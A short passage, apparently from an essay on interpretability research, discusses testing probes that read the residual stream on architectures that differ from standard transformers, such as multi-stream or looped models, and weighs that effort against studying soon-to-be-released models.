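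The tests would need architectures that differ in the parts a tool relies on. For a probe that reads the residual stream, a model that has several streams or runs the same layers repeatedly would be a harder test than Mamba or RWKV. The tests also take time from other work, and a team that expects powerful AI within three years might do better to spend that time on the models that developers are about to release.
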